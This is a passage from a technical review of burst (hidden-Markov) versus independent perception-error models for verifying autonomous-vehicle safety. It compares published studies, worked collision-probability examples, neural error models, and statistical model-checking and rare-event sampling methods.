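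Another option is to render new views from recorded drives. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) compares real and rendered images on 14 nuScenes sequences. Two driving networks planned similar paths on both, and their collision rates were similar or lower on the rendered images. Scenes with added or moved vehicles have no real images for comparison, and physical tests of them tend to be few. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* supports its simulations with two real drives towards a partly hidden stop sign, at 10 and 25 miles per hour. The drives showed kinds of failure similar to those in the simulations, but two drives are too few to confirm a failure rate.

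Simulation can make a limited number of real tests more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair each of n real runs with a simulation of the same scenario and add k runs that are only simulated. The extra runs show whether the n scenarios were unusually easy or hard, and the estimate is corrected accordingly. Its variance is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × (variance of a single real result)

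where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With ρ = 0.9 and unlimited simulation, engineers need only about a fifth as many real runs.

The saving is likely to be smaller for rare collisions. If real and simulated collisions coincided as often as the planner's collisions coincide with its substitute's, ρ would be 0.58 and the saving would be about a third. A burst error model would probably save less, because it draws its degraded periods at random, and these seldom coincide with the glare or fog in the real run.

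## How much accuracy burst models gain over independent errors

For the braking car, adding a hidden condition multiplies the computed collision probability by more than 50 million. The parameters are invented, though, and the factor for a real detector could be much smaller. Measured evidence is thin, with one direct comparison for perception errors and a larger body of results on lost packets.

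### Comparisons on detectors

Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems* that successive images are not independent in practice, so an error in one frame makes errors in the next frames likely. In a drone-control simulator, their Markov model estimated control performance better than a model with independent errors did. This supports burst models, but one simulated control task does not show how large the gain would be for a braking car.

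At a fixed miss rate, bursts don't change the average rate of detections, although Samal and colleagues describe their effect as a lower sample rate for the controller. With the braking car's parameters, detections are 1.11 frames apart on average under either assumption. Bursts do increase the average time since the last detection, measured at a random moment, from 0.11 frames with independent errors to 0.31 frames in the hidden-state model. This would barely affect a controller that is sensitive only to the average delay, but bursts would have a much larger effect on one that fails after a second without a detection.

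Other closed-loop studies test only one of the two kinds of error model. The 2023 experiments by Piazzoni and colleagues had no runs with independent misses, which they could have added by giving both rows of each transition matrix the same values. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), the detection probability depends only on the current scene, so earlier misses have no effect. The error model that Sadeghi and colleagues compared with a real detector has no memory either.

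Samal and colleagues' study therefore appears to be the only published closed-loop test of both assumptions for perception errors. Private data may be one reason for the lack of other tests. Five of the nine earlier error-modelling studies that Piazzoni and colleagues list used datasets that other researchers cannot access.

### What the miss rate and mean run length leave open

*Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models*, a study of radio links, examines how well two common statistics, the loss rate and the mean length of a loss run, determine the risk of a long outage. Its data come from packet losses, so the sizes of the errors it reports may not carry over to detectors, but the mathematical argument applies to any sequence of successes and failures.

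In the main example, 20% of packets are lost, loss runs average 2.5 slots, and the system fails if no packet arrives for ten slots in a row. The observed Markov model with this loss rate and average run length gives a failure probability of 0.042 over 60 slots. Other channels with the same two statistics but a memory of two slots instead of one have failure probabilities from 0.0013 to 0.289.

The range is wide because the two statistics don't determine what happens after two losses in a row. They imply a probability of 0.12 that two given neighbouring slots are both losses, but the chance ρ that a run of two losses continues can be anywhere between 0.37 and 0.95, if every outcome always has a probability of at least 5%. The observed Markov model sets ρ to 0.6, the same as the chance of a loss after a single loss.

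A run that reaches ten slots must either fill the first ten slots or start just after a success, at one of 50 later positions. The expected number of such runs is

0.12 × ρ⁸ × [1 + 50(1 − ρ)]

| Chance ρ that a run of two losses continues | Runs of two or more losses per 100 slots | Share of these runs that reach ten | Expected ten-slot outages in 60 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (lowest) | 7.6 | 0.03% | 0.0013 |
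| 0.60 (observed Markov) | 4.8 | 1.7% | 0.042 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 47% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 (highest) | 0.6 | 66% | 0.28 |

Longer runs must also be rarer here, as with degraded periods of a fixed mean length, so the most persistent channel is not the worst one. If the system operates for only ten slots, this trade-off disappears and the most persistent channel is the worst. The same applies to the braking car, because only its first ten frames matter.

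The relative uncertainty grows with the length of the outage that causes failure. For a 12-slot limit, the observed Markov model gives a failure probability of 0.015 and the worst compatible channel gives 0.24. For a 20-slot limit, the figures are 0.0002 and 0.14. Interval methods produced worst cases too high to be useful, between 0.80 and 0.98, when an adversary could choose each success probability separately in every slot.

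The measured links came from FlockLab, a testbed of small radio devices. For each of 171 links, the researchers chose the shortest outage limit at which the observed Markov model put the risk at 1% or less. The measured risk was above 1% on 55% of the links. With a second slot of memory, the model still underestimated the risk on 85% of links. On two of the burstiest links, the one-slot model predicted 17% and 10% of the measured risk, and the two-slot model predicted 39% and 26%. On another 20% of links, all with short bursts, the one-slot model clearly overestimated the risk. Some of the errors may also come from pooling tests made under different conditions.

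Two frames of memory would be enough for the braking car, since a model with that much memory gives a collision probability of 0.0044, close to the hidden-state model's 0.0046. But on the simulated channel with slow shadowing and 5% loss, the chance that a run of losses continued kept rising as the run grew longer, from 0.76 to 0.92. A detector exposed to both passing glare and long fog banks would probably behave more like that channel.

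A hidden condition does not make long runs more likely in Gilbert's original model, where every loss reveals the bad state. In the paper's tests of such channels, the observed Markov model's risk was correct to within 0.3%, but only when the system used every slot. With 15 transmissions spread over 60 slots and a 12-slot limit, the risk rose from 0.060 to 0.127 as the loss rate in the bad state fell from 100% to 65%, while the overall loss rate and mean run length stayed the same.

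Skipping slots can change which of two channels is safer. In one pair, the first channel had a failure probability of 0.0009 and the second 0.0002 when the system transmitted in every slot, but these rose to 0.003 and 0.045 when it transmitted in every second slot. The second channel had shorter loss runs, but its losses often returned after a single success, and that success could fall in a skipped slot. A detector that processes every second image to save power could have the same problem.

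### When the gain is large, small or reversed

How much a burst model matters depends on how many misses the controller tolerates. Suppose a detector with the braking car's parameters gets 12 frames to recognise an object, and the controller requires a certain number of detections among them:

| Detections required in 12 frames | Failure probability, independent | Failure probability, hidden |
|---|---|---|
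| 12 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.00004 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0024 |

If the controller tolerates at most one miss, bursts roughly halve the risk compared with independent errors, because the misses fall in fewer encounters and more encounters have none. If it tolerates two misses, both models give nearly the same risk. If failure takes seven misses, the independent model's estimate of the risk is too low by a factor of about 1,500, and if it takes 12, by a factor of about three billion.

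The models also agree when each missed frame does separate harm. If every miss lets one defective part past an inspection camera, the expected number of parts that get past depends only on the miss rate.

The two models can give very different risks and still lead to the same decision. Suppose the braking car may miss a pedestrian throughout the approach at most once in a million encounters. Meeting this target takes six frames under the independent model and 37 under the hidden-state model, so the choice of model changes the decision only for windows of 6 to 36 frames, or 0.6 to 3.6 seconds at ten frames a second. A car that needs only one detection in ten seconds is safe enough under either model, although the two probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends on the distribution of outage lengths, since even a few pedestrians who are never detected would push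 the risk above the target.

Many driving failures fall inside such a window. In the stopped-car example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a crash requires 14 misses in a row, or 1.4 seconds at the same frame rate. The probability is 0.0013 in the hidden-state model and below 1 in 100 trillion if errors are independent. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated highway driving and made the car ahead disappear from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

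### Bursts that lower the risk

In the 2020 simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, long gaps in detection were dangerous when the car followed another vehicle. Frequent losses of the track were dangerous in the jaywalking test, because the pedestrian was not yet in the car's path and the software needed a speed estimate to foresee the collision. Missed detections would cause the same problem if each one reset the track. With the braking car's parameters, the chance of ten detections in a row is 0.36 if errors are independent and 0.68 in the hidden-state model, so bursts would do less harm than independent errors in this case.

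Bursts also matter when engineers count errors to predict collisions. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the traffic situation is dangerous. It models the number of errors with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that errors arrive independently. For German highways, it concludes that a car needs a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000 to average a million hours between collisions.

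The multiplication still gives the right average if errors are correlated over time, as long as each "error" is a whole episode. Oboril and colleagues let engineers count either clips or single frames. Suppose the braking car's detector watches a pedestrian for an hour. It misses about 3,500 frames, which form about 3,200 separate runs if errors are independent but only about 1,400 in the hidden-state model. If each run can cause at most one collision, counting frames overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5 in the hidden-state model.

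A different kind of dependence can make the same calculation too optimistic. Oboril and colleagues treat errors and dangerous situations as independent of each other. But a parked van can cause both by hiding a pedestrian who then steps out from behind it.

Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, measured the effect of bursts directly by changing the pattern of losses while keeping the loss rate fixed. Their four simulated robots receive destinations by radio, so this is again evidence about messages rather than detections. The bursty channel is a Gilbert–Elliott model that loses 2% of messages in the good state and 95% in the bad one. The table shows the share of destinations the robots reached:

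| Loss rate and method | Independent losses | Bursty losses |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, one copy of each message | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| 40%, two copies | 86.1% | 68.3% |
| 80%, one copy | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 80%, two copies | 21.9% | 17.5% |

With one copy, bursts made little difference. The robots can use any message that arrives before they need the next destination, and a short outage only delays them. Each figure comes from 30 runs of 12 destinations, so gaps of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

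With two copies and 40% loss, the independent model was far too optimistic. It assumes that the second copy cuts the loss rate from 40% to 16%, but if both copies are sent in the same channel state, the rate falls only to about 37%. The model was therefore nearly right about the original system but overestimated the benefit of sending a second copy. Engineers could overestimate the benefit of a second camera in the same way if they use this model to decide whether the camera is worth its cost.

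### A per-image requirement for an aircraft braking aid

Engineers sometimes work backwards from a safety target to the miss rate a detector is allowed to have. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

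The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the detector must recognise the sign from 85 metres away. Allowing three seconds for the pilot to react and about 20 metres for braking leaves 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign after at least six detections, in any order, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. For independent misses with probability m, the failure probability is

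sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)^(12 − i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This equals the target at m = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 in 100,000.

The braking car's detector, with a miss rate of 0.098, would meet this requirement. But its failure probability in the hidden-state model is 0.066 (see the table of 12-frame rules), about 330 times the target. A detector that misses one sign in ten throughout the approach and detects the rest in every frame also has a miss rate of 0.1, but it fails in one encounter out of ten, 500 times the target.

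Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the independence condition is not met. He defends the derivation by arguing that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a detector verified to meet the requirements will also meet the safety target. The two examples show that meeting the per-image limit alone does not guarantee this, because consistent failure on a few signs can produce the same average miss rate as random errors on all of them.

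As the paper's other, stronger safeguard, Pai says that engineers must verify the system on correlated data against all the requirements, including the limit on unrecognised signs. Testing that limit directly would expose both detectors, but it takes many approaches. Pai calculates that a test of the per-image miss rate needs at least 26,393 independent images. Collected in sequences of 12, that many images would cover only about 2,200 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 2 in 10,000 approaches, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no failures.

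A burst model could give engineers a more useful design target. If degraded periods and error rates match those of the braking car, no more than about 3 in 10,000 frames can be degraded for the system to meet its safety objective. The average miss rate would then be about 2%, and almost all of those misses would be isolated and harmless. Making degraded periods rarer or shorter would reduce the risk, while lowering the miss rate in clear frames would improve the average but do almost nothing for safety.

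## Recurrent and generative error models compared with hidden Markov models

A Gilbert–Elliott model carries only one fact from frame to frame, whether the condition is clear or degraded. Neural networks can carry much more, and researchers have trained several kinds to imitate detector errors. But a model checker cannot list the states of such a network, so engineers usually have to estimate failure probabilities by simulation.

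### What a recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its memory vector h, and updates it in every frame:

next h = f(W x + H h + b)

The vector x holds the current inputs, such as distance and occlusion, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and training determines W, H and b. To generate misses, engineers include the previous outcome in x. A final layer turns the hidden state h into the probability of a miss, and the software uses that probability to draw the next outcome.

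The Bayes update for the Gilbert–Elliott model has a similar form, and its memory is a single number, the probability that the next frame is degraded. A large enough recurrent network can imitate that update closely, and it can also learn rules that a few hidden states cannot express. In the 200-frame tunnel, the network can store the frame count in one number in h, while a chain of sub-states needs 200 states. It can use another number to store the fact that this pedestrian has been hard to detect since she appeared.

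Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning patterns that span many frames, because the training signal from distant frames shrinks to almost nothing. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks reduce this problem with a memory cell and learned gates that control what the cell stores, forgets and passes on.

### The early recurrent models

In *Towards Modeling of Perception Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra, Choudhury and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks on the KITTI driving data to model errors in the two-dimensional boxes that a camera system draws around objects. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that error models of such different kinds cannot be compared by their scores.

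An exception is *Recurrent Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Autonomous Driving Sensor Modelling* (Arnelid, Listo Zec and Mohammadiha, 2019), which tested a recurrent network against the input-driven HMM fitted to the Volvo data. The team had access to both models and the same private data. The tracks came from four days of driving and averaged 197 frames.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into an artificial error sequence, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish artificial sequences from real ones. Arnelid and colleagues use LSTM networks for both, and both receive measurements of the surroundings as input. They changed an earlier design by giving the noise its own recurrent network and adding a direct path from the measurements to the output layer.

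| Lower is better | Input-driven HMM | Earlier GAN | Generator trained alone | Improved GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the distribution of errors | 0.130 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.082 |
| Mismatch in step-to-step changes | 0.150 | 0.527 | 0.550 | 0.110 |
| Trajectory error | 0.670 | 0.448 | 0.392 | 0.503 |

The improved GAN beat the HMM on all three measures, by 25% to 37%. The comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, because Arnelid and colleagues trained several networks and apparently chose the best one on the same validation tracks. In the table, the generator trained alone has the lowest trajectory error but the worst distributions, which confirms that trajectory error is a poor guide to distribution quality.

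The GAN's more serious fault for the braking car is that, like all the trained networks, it generated unrealistic errors at the start of each track, because the LSTM memory needs several frames of input to build up. The braking car's first ten frames decide whether it collides. Running the network beforehand would not easily help, since its inputs describe a tracked object that has not yet appeared. An HMM avoids this problem by drawing its first hidden state according to the long-run share of time spent in each state.

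A GAN also provides no formula for the probability of a recorded sequence, so engineers cannot compute its log-likelihood on held-out data. The study covered errors in position and speed, so it does not show that a GAN would reproduce runs of misses better than an HMM.

### Later models concentrate on the scene

Several later models describe the current scene in more detail than an HMM does but don't take earlier errors into account. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) uses two Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random and assumes that similar inputs give similar values, so its predictions are less certain where there are few training examples. One process predicts whether the PointPillars detector misses an object, and the other predicts the errors in position and angle. Both use seven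 inputs that describe the object's position, angle, size and visibility, and they were fitted to 65,500 examples from nuScenes.

Whether such a model produces bursts depends on how the simulator samples it. If it draws one random function per encounter and keeps it, neighbouring frames have similar inputs and therefore similar miss probabilities. If it draws a new value in every frame, the errors are independent given the scene. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe adding noise at each step based on the current state, which suggests that they draw a new value in every frame. Engineers can also make time an input, so that errors close together in time are correlated.

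Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of their input by its relevance to each output. Zhu and Feng apply a transformer to the chain of vehicles that may block the view of a target. Another input is an estimate of how many laser rays reach the target, computed using 720 directions at each of two heights. Misses can persist in this model because a truck that blocks the view in one frame usually still blocks it in the next.

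The reported area under the curve (AUC) is 0.94 on simulated data and 0.86 on nuScenes. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen missed vehicle as harder to detect than a randomly chosen detected one. A high AUC does not guarantee accurate probabilities, because halving every miss probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the predicted probability of ten independent misses in a row 1,024 times smaller.

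*EMPERROR* generates the detections for a whole scene together. Its transformer assigns each object 32 random numbers, whose distribution depends on the other objects and the map, and then turns them into detections. It can therefore reproduce false positives and errors that affect a group of parked cars. On the camera detector DETR3D, the mismatch between the model's precision and the detector's was 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the best model that treats objects separately. Without the part that generates false positives, the mismatch rose to 0.051, so most of the gain came from that part.

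The *EMPERROR* project page shows sequences in which the model draws new random numbers at every time step. The errors still look consistent from frame to frame because the scene changes slowly. Fog that is missing from the scene description would not make the modeled errors consistent in this way. Keeping the same random numbers for a whole encounter would make errors last too long when the scene description doesn't explain them. A realistic version would let the numbers change gradually, which would make it a hidden Markov model with a continuous hidden state.

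Scene descriptions leave much of the variation in detection unexplained. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a small network on 37,498 labelled objects to predict detection from each object's type, position, angle and occlusion. Its prediction loss was 0.226, only 13% below the 0.260 obtained by always predicting the average detection rate. They list weather, time of day and reflections from the road among the missing factors, any of which could be a hidden condition.

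Transformers and diffusion models can also generate sequences of errors. A transformer can predict each outcome from a window of earlier frames. A diffusion model starts with random noise for the whole sequence and removes it in steps, so it can generate the beginning and end of an outage jointly. This makes it hard to use in a closed loop, because the car's braking changes later scenes for which the model has already generated errors. Engineers would have to generate short segments and condition each one on what has happened so far.

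### Why these models do not fit an exact model checker

PRISM and Storm need a finite list of states. The hidden condition adds a variable with two possible values to each state, but a recurrent network adds a vector of continuous numbers. Rounding each of 32 numbers to ten levels would give 10³² memory states before counting the car's positions.

A transformer that takes only the last 20 outcomes as input has a finite memory, with about a million possible histories. PRISM could store that many for a very simple plant. With a window of 100 outcomes, there are about 10³⁰ histories.

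The braking car is an exception, because only one sequence of outcomes leads to a collision. Engineers can calculate the collision probability without sampling by feeding a recurrent network ten misses in a row, with the distances at which they would occur, and multiplying the ten miss probabilities it returns. If the network had learned the running example perfectly, the product would be 0.0046. This works for networks that output a probability for each outcome, but not for a GAN, whose hidden noise also affects the result. It is also impractical for the 100-frame drive behind a cyclist, where a huge number of sequences lead to a collision.

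### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs and counts the failures. It needs only a program that can generate runs, so any of these error models will do. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For an error of 0.001 with 99% confidence, n is about 2.65 million. *EMPERROR* processes roughly 190 scenes a second on an older graphics card, so 2.65 million ten-frame approaches would take about 39 hours.

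Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for a probability near one half. For a true probability of 0.0046, the normal approximation gives the same precision, an error of 0.001, with about 30,000 runs. But that error is more than a fifth of the braking car's risk, and it would be far too large for estimating a risk of one in a million.

For small probabilities, the relative error matters more than the absolute error. With N runs and a failure probability μ, the relative error is approximately 1/√(Nμ). Estimating a probability of 0.0046 to within 10% therefore takes about 22,000 runs, and estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% takes about ten billion.

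Assuming that errors are independent can greatly increase the number of simulations needed to observe a failure. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations* gives the example of a detector that misses 1% of images and causes a crash if it misses an obstacle in 20 images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, so observing one would take about 10⁴⁰ simulations. If the detector instead missed one obstacle in 100 in every image and detected the rest, a few hundred simulations would probably show a crash.

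### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose the braking car has independent misses with probability 0.098, but engineers simulate it with a miss probability of 0.8. About 11% of runs then end in a collision. Weighting each collision by (0.098/0.8)¹⁰ and averaging over all runs gives an estimate of the true probability, 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹. A thousand runs estimate it to within about 9%, while plain simulation would need more than a trillion runs for the same accuracy.

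In the hidden-state model, engineers can start every run in the degraded condition and multiply the result by 0.1. This ignores collisions in runs that start in the clear condition, which contribute only about 0.25% of the total. Estimating the rest to within 10% takes about 2,100 runs instead of 22,000. It is less obvious what to change in a neural model.

Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore train a second network to choose the changed miss probabilities. Their simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, and the car in front brakes suddenly:

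| Method | Crashes in final runs | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Fixed 50% detection rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% detection rate, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned detection rate | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed rate produced plenty of crashes, but those runs included many unnecessary misses at safe distances, which made them extremely unlikely under the original error model. The learned rate lowered detection mainly where a miss was dangerous. Training took ten stages of 100 runs each, followed by the final 100 runs.

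Even the last estimate has a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, about three quarters of its value. The error model's lack of memory creates a larger uncertainty. A hidden cause that blinded the detector in one encounter in a million could raise the true risk by many orders of magnitude, and more efficient sampling would not reveal it.

Adaptive multilevel splitting, the method in their 2024 paper, estimates the probability of breaking a traffic rule without a learned set of miss probabilities. It starts with 250 runs and measures how close each came to breaking the rule. At each stage, it discards the 25 safest runs, copies randomly chosen remaining runs up to the point where they passed the current danger threshold, and simulates new endings for the copies. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so after M stages the estimate is 0.9^M times the share of runs that break the rule.

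The test was a motorway lane change with four rules. Innes and Ramamoorthy used 100,000 plain simulations as the reference:

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.000007 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Keep traffic flowing | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Do not pass faster traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 |

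Splitting was much more reliable than learned importance sampling, but its estimate for the rarest rule was seven times too high. It was also less efficient than it appears in the comparison with 250 plain simulations. Reaching a probability of 0.002 takes about 59 stages, or roughly 1,700 full and partial runs. An estimate from that many plain simulations would have a standard deviation of 0.0011, while splitting's estimates had a spread of 0.0021 over five repetitions. Splitting should do better than plain simulation when failures are much rarer. Its estimates converge as the number of runs grows, but their error has no guaranteed bound for a fixed number of runs.

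With a burst model, each copied run must include the hidden state or, for a recurrent network, the memory vector. If the simulator copies only the vehicles' positions, each copy starts with a new hidden state and loses the outage that brought the car close to failure.

### Extracting a finite model from a network

Engineers can also replace a trained network with a finite model and check that model exactly. One method records the memory vectors that occur in simulation, groups similar ones and counts the transitions between groups. Another generates a long artificial log from the network and fits an HMM to it with Baum–Welch. The network can generate millions of frames under any chosen conditions, so the length of the log no longer limits the precision of the HMM fit.

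The remaining error comes from the simplification. If a network has learned the mixture of short and long outages, a model with two hidden states gives a collision probability of 0.0046 instead of 0.0062. Adding a third hidden state removes the difference.

When the correct structure is unknown, we need a bound on the difference between the two models' failure probabilities. If their miss probabilities never differ by more than ε after the same history, their failure probabilities over n frames differ by at most nε. For ten frames and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.01, more than twice the braking car's risk. A relative bound is more useful here. If each miss probability is within 1% of the network's, the probability of ten misses is within about 10% of the network's.

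Both bounds must hold for every history that can occur, but sampling mostly covers the common ones. A stricter method finds the lowest and highest probabilities within each group of memory vectors and puts them into an interval Markov chain. This gives a valid bound for the network, but the ranges are hard to compute for a large network, and wide groups make the bound pessimistic.

### Using the richer model to test the simpler one

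A neural model is most useful when engineers have data from many drives and errors depend on complicated scenes. It can represent occlusion by several vehicles, gradual changes and outages of almost any length without a separate state for each. An HMM has few parameters, works with small logs and gives exact answers. Exact answers also make small design changes easy to compare, because a calculated difference between two tracker settings is a real property of the model, while a simulated difference may be sampling noise.

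A larger network does not make up for missing data, and it can memorise the few outages in a small log. The HMM gives an exact answer, but only for the fitted model.

The two approaches work well together. Engineers can first find which outages the controller cannot tolerate. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) hide one vehicle from a simulated car for the whole scenario. If this causes a crash, they shorten the gap step by step until it is barely long enough to cause one. They then restore some detections at random, keeping only changes that raise the perception score while the car still crashes. One of their scores penalises the longest unbroken gap, because a tracker usually removes brief flicker.

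*EMPERROR* supports a similar search through its random numbers. With the detector BEVFormer, the search raised the share of scenes where the planned path led to a collision from 3.36% to 6.20%. It kept each random number within three standard deviations of its mean, but a combination of many moderately unusual numbers can still be very unlikely. Such searches therefore find dangerous error patterns but don't measure how often they occur.

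Engineers can then calculate the frequency of those patterns with an HMM and compare it with simulations of a recurrent network trained on the same drives. About 15,000 simulations are enough to distinguish a frequency of 0.0062 from a calculated 0.0046 with 80% probability. If the results differ, the network's runs of misses can show whether the HMM needs another hidden state or a different duration distribution. Engineers must then test the revised HMM on held-out drives, because the network may have learned a pattern that exists only in the training log. Even if the two models agree, both may fail to represent conditions absent from the recorded drives, such as fog.
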